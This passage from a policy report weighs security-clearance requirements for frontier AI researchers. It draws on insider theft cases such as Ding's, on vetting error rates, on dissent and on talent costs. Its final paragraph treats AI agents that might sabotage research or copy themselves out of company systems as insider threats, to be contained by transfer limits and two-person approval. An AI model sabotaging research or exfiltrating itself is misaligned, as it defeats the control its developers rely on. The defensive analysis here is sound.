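| SL5 Task Force | Anyone who enters a Red Zone unescorted | The company, perhaps with government help |
| Just Security | The few who can copy raw weights or disable safeguards | The company, perhaps with government help |

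Only Aschenbrenner clearly calls for government clearances for everyone. Thiergart and colleagues describe their system as the strongest feasible private approximation of a clearance, but leave open whether it would be good enough.

### How bad is security now?

Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that employees had warned about weak security since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Some employees who took their concerns to senior leaders and the board concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. One complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could read the details of projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred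 thieves, but an AI agent can now search it for them.

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, tightly controlled repositories and that the shared one doesn't contain model weights. The critics are anonymous, but the company's actions give their claims some support. According to one of the sources, executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure in August.

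Anthropic's evidence comes from its stock-market filing, quoted by Constantin: "We have been and expect that we will continue to be targeted" by applicants using false identities. "Have been" means this has already happened, whereas many of the harms companies list in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, are only possibilities. The quoted sentence doesn't include how many applicants there were or whether Anthropic hired any of them. Careful identity checks would catch many such applicants without requiring clearances.

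Anthropic has also had security failures that didn't involve spies. In March 2026 it accidentally exposed source code for Claude Code, its coding tool. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that unauthorized users reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April. Clearing every researcher would not have prevented the publishing mistake and might not have covered the contractor.

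#### The Ding case

The best-documented theft from a frontier company was by Linwei Ding, a Google engineer. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and supercomputing software to his personal cloud account. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

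He pasted text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them. According to the indictment, which Aschenbrenner quotes, this helped him avoid immediate detection.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On September 1 the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network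 (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

The case is strong evidence that an insider at a well-defended company can keep taking valuable material for months, but it is weaker evidence of state espionage than it seemed after the original verdict.

### What would a clearance have caught?

A clearance requirement would have kept Ding away from this work, but only because he is a Chinese citizen. He joined Google in 2019 and began stealing three years later, when a Chinese company was trying to recruit him. If an American had done the same, an investigation at hiring would have found no plan to steal, because there wasn't one yet.

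Continuous vetting might have done better, because its automated checks cover foreign travel as well as things like arrests and debts. Prosecutors alleged that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office while Ding was in China, so travel records might have helped. Automated checks are unlikely to pick up a private conversation about a job, however. Cleared employees must report foreign contacts and outside jobs, but Ding hid his from Google and would presumably have hidden them from the government too. Google could also have blocked uploads to personal accounts, which would have worked regardless of his nationality.

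The cases below differ in how much a clearance rule could have done:

| Person | Citizenship | Would a clearance rule have kept them out? | What else might have stopped them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | Chinese | Yes, because of citizenship | Blocking uploads to personal accounts |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI (accused) | Saudi | Yes, if it covered his engineering job | Limits on internal searches, checks for listening devices |
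| Chenguang Gong, defense technology | American and Chinese | Not automatically | Limits on bulk file transfers |
| Edward Snowden, NSA contractor | American | No, he had a clearance | Tighter limits on system administrators |
| Jack Teixeira, Air National Guard | American | No, he had a clearance | Supervisors acting on warnings |

Alfozan is the engineer accused of hiding the recording device in an OpenAI conference room. According to a court filing, he also used an AI tool for employees to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. A clearance wouldn't give an employee more reason to see that information, so a company could restrict such searches for everyone.

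Gong transferred more than 3,600 files from his employer. The files included technology for detecting missile launches, according to the US Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced*. He received 46 months in prison. As a US citizen, he was eligible for a clearance, so a citizenship test alone would not have stopped him.

People who argue that clearances fail usually cite Snowden and Teixeira. Snowden, who had worked for the CIA before becoming an NSA contractor, leaked a vast collection of documents in 2013. Teixeira began sharing classified information in an online chat group in 2022. The vetting system depended on colleagues to report what they saw. The Air Force's inspector general later found that people in Teixeira's unit had seen him looking at intelligence he didn't need, and that some of them had not fully reported it.

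Both men also worked in computer support, not analysis. The equivalent at an AI company would be someone who maintains the servers that hold the weights, and a rule written for "researchers" could leave that person out.

#### Why the failures don't give a rate

The cases of two famous leakers aren't enough to judge how well clearances work. An average leak rate wouldn't be enough either, because most cleared people never have access to anything like Snowden's collection. About 3.9 million people are enrolled in the government's continuous vetting. If ten of them had caused serious leaks over ten years (an invented figure), the average would be one leaker a year for every 3.9 million people, but the rate among people with access like Snowden's could be much higher.

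The count also misses spies who haven't been caught. A count taken in 2000, for example, would have listed Ana Montes, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, as a success. She was arrested in 2001 after spying for Cuba for about 16 years, and she had passed a polygraph.

Successes are even harder to see. A refused clearance may have stopped a spy or an honest person with a complicated family, and some spies never apply because they expect an investigation. Measuring the effect would require comparing cleared and uncleared people with similar access to similar secrets. But governments rarely give uncleared people the same secrets, and AI companies have had too few known thefts for a comparison.

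The cases show that a clearance is not enough unless access is also limited and people are watching for trouble, but removing clearances might still change the number of leaks.

### Arguments for a universal requirement

Supporters can argue that clearances would deter theft and leaks, since Teixeira got 15 years in prison and Ding got less than one. But Teixeira's sentence was longer largely because of the law protecting the information he leaked, not because he held a clearance. Clearing Google's engineers would not make Google's chip designs classified, so a thief would still face trade-secret charges, which already carry up to ten years per count. To threaten researchers with the penalties for leaking classified information, the government would have to classify the research itself, which it generally can't do with private work today.

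Clearances would also let officials share threat intelligence, such as a warning that a foreign intelligence service is recruiting someone on a manager's team. This is a good reason to clear security staff and a few managers, but not to clear everyone they supervise.

Cleared safety researchers could examine how the military uses a model, or see the government's questions about nuclear weapons instead of only a summary of the results. Clearing one or two people per company might not be enough, because the person who reads the questions also has to understand how engineers trained the model. A company would benefit from clearing several people from different technical teams, but it wouldn't need to clear researchers whose work is unrelated, such as those improving the model's Spanish.

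Aschenbrenner's larger safety argument is that a lead of one or two years would let American companies slow down when a model looks dangerous, while a lead of one or two months would force them to race. He therefore thinks tighter security is worthwhile even if it slows research by 10 percent. Over two years, that would mean losing about 2.4 months of progress, which is a small loss if it protects a lead of a year or more.

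The calculation changes if the lead is short or the slowdown is larger. Some estimates put Chinese models only about 90 days behind. That might mean secrets are already leaking, as Aschenbrenner warned, or that Chinese companies are good at research or at learning from American models' answers. Clearances would not prevent the last two. Excluding a large part of the workforce could also slow research by far more than 10 percent.

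His argument that companies need a common rule is more convincing. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by AsiaOne, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". If companies fear that rivals will skip a precaution that slows their work, all of them may skip it. A binding rule would remove that fear, but it could require strong company vetting and access controls instead of clearances.

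### Arguments against

#### Talent and delay

The most obvious objection is that companies would lose talent. At Tarn AI, the fictional company from earlier sections, a universal clearance requirement would take all 40 non-citizens off frontier work, including Jonas, who is German.

Supporters could reply that Congress might create a new clearance open to trusted foreigners. Enrico Fermi is a good precedent, since he worked on the atomic bomb while he was still an Italian citizen and the United States was at war with Italy. But investigators need to check a person's past, and Chinese officials are unlikely to help them check a researcher's life in Shanghai. The new clearance might work well for Jonas but badly for Chinese researchers, the largest group of foreign AI researchers.

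Citizens would also have to wait, about eight months on average for a Top Secret clearance. The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to reach the highest security level within six months of deciding to. A company that planned to rely on government clearances would have to start applying for them before it knew it needed them.

Some of the people waiting for clearances would be safety researchers. *Implications of the AI security gap* argues that security strong enough to stop a state would greatly slow both safety and capabilities research. Aschenbrenner's best answer is that adding restrictions gradually would be much less disruptive than imposing them all in an emergency. That is a good reason to build secure rooms and networks early, since they take years, but a weaker reason to exclude people early.

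#### Dissent

A universal requirement could also weaken outside criticism. Many useful warnings about AI companies have come from people who quit and then spoke out, but a cleared researcher who left would still have to keep classified information secret. The effect might be small if the research itself stayed unclassified, but it would be very large in a project like Aschenbrenner's, where most of what a researcher knew could be classified.

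Requiring clearances for all frontier researchers would give the government more power over those who disagree with it. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission took away the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the Los Alamos laboratory and later opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. The Energy Department voided that decision in 2022. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former cybersecurity official who had contradicted his claims about the 2020 election. He also suspended the clearances of people at Krebs's employer, the security company SentinelOne. If every frontier researcher needed a clearance, a similar order could stop frontier research at a whole company.

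Aschenbrenner would answer that elected governments are more accountable than chief executives, and that unvetted employees can do great harm too. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) offers a more practical reply by proposing formal channels for dissent, stronger whistleblower protections and a way for technical staff to trigger an emergency pause. Existing law also forbids officials to revoke a clearance in retaliation for lawful whistleblowing, and provides for appeals within the government. These protections would help, but a researcher who merely criticized policy on television might not qualify as a whistleblower, and courts rarely second-guess revocations. If clearances were not required for all frontier researchers, the same researcher could lose the clearance and keep working on frontier models.

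Requiring clearances for all frontier researchers would also create a file on each of them that a spy could steal and use for blackmail, since applicants must disclose foreign contacts, debts and other sensitive matters. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* describes how Chinese state hackers stole 22 million such records from the US government. The government could protect the records better now, but a company would avoid the risk of losing them by not collecting them.

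#### Signals to rivals

*Against Aschenbrenner* argues that treating AI as a national security race makes the race more likely. If hundreds of American researchers moved into secure buildings, Chinese leaders might reasonably conclude that the United States was building a weapon and start a secret project of their own. Supporters of clearances can reply that China is already spying and investing heavily, so the move would tell it little.

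The history of the atomic bomb supports both sides. In 1940 Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish measurements showing that graphite could work in a reactor. According to Aschenbrenner, this kept German physicists from correcting a mistaken result of their own, so they pursued a less practical design. Historians disagree about how much it mattered. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on fission. He took the silence as evidence of a bomb project and wrote to Stalin urging him to start one.

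A clearance requirement would probably send a weaker signal than a move to a government site, because researchers could keep publishing. The forecasts behind the larger proposal have also had mixed results. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, and notes that commercial deals and looser export controls are at odds with the security response Aschenbrenner expected.

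### Everyone, or only the most sensitive jobs?

The government doesn't require a clearance for all its employees. As Just Security points out, the government grades positions by the damage the person holding them could do and investigates people accordingly. An AI company could screen its employees the same way.

Suppose 15 of Tarn's 100 researchers can copy raw weights, run weapons-related tests or disable safeguards, and that six of the 15 are not citizens. The effects of three possible rules are quite different:

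| Rule | Researchers covered | Effect on non-citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Government clearance for all frontier work | 100 | 40 lose frontier work |
| Government clearance for sensitive duties | 15 | 6 change duties |
| Strict company vetting for sensitive duties | 15 | None lose access automatically |

The narrower rules also lead to fewer wrongful rejections. Suppose a larger company has 1,000 researchers, two of them spies, and its vetting catches half of all spies but wrongly rejects 5 percent of loyal people. If the company vets everyone, it will on average catch one spy and reject about 50 loyal researchers. If it vets only the 40 people who can copy weights, it will wrongly reject about two. When spies are rare, even a fairly accurate process will reject many more loyal people than spies.

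The 960 researchers outside that group could include both spies, so the company must make sure that none of them can reach the weights. Technical limits can provide much of this protection. Thiergart and colleagues propose physically restricting how fast data can leave the machines that hold a protected model. If the weights took up 2 terabytes and the limit were 100 kilobytes per second, copying them out would take about 231 days. They also propose requiring two people to approve critical operations, so that no spy, cleared or not, could act alone.

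The three kinds of sensitive duty don't need the same vetting. Government clearances make the most sense for people who run weapons-related tests, because the best test questions may be classified. People who can copy weights handle trade secrets, and people who can disable safeguards may handle nothing secret. For both groups, thorough vetting by the company, a second person's approval and close monitoring seem more useful than permission to read classified documents. Government help with the vetting could still be valuable, since a company can't search intelligence files for an applicant's name.

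The best argument for a wider rule is that ideas are harder to contain than weights. A researcher can explain a new training method in conversation, and no limit on data transfer will stop that. Aschenbrenner thinks such methods could be worth as much to a rival as ten to a hundred times more computing power. But he estimates that only dozens of people at a company need the key details of any one breakthrough. He cites trading firms that keep equally portable secrets without government clearances, though few of them have to resist a foreign intelligence service. On his estimate, a company could strictly vet those dozens for as long as the secret mattered, but it would have to accept the drawbacks of withholding the details from their colleagues.

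A targeted rule could also base vetting on which model a researcher uses instead of on their job. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends stronger protection for the riskiest models that companies use internally, such as versions without safeguards. Under that approach, a researcher might need strict vetting to use an unrestricted model but only ordinary checks to use the public one. The company would need an accurate list of its internal models, including copies made for a single experiment.

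None of these rules would cover AI agents, which do a growing share of research work inside the companies and may be able to read more code in an hour than Ding took in a year. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's systems as a kind of insider threat, and expect many of the defenses against spies to work on it too. Isolated networks, transfer limits and two-person approval would work on such a model, but a clearance wouldn't, because a model has no relatives or debts to investigate.
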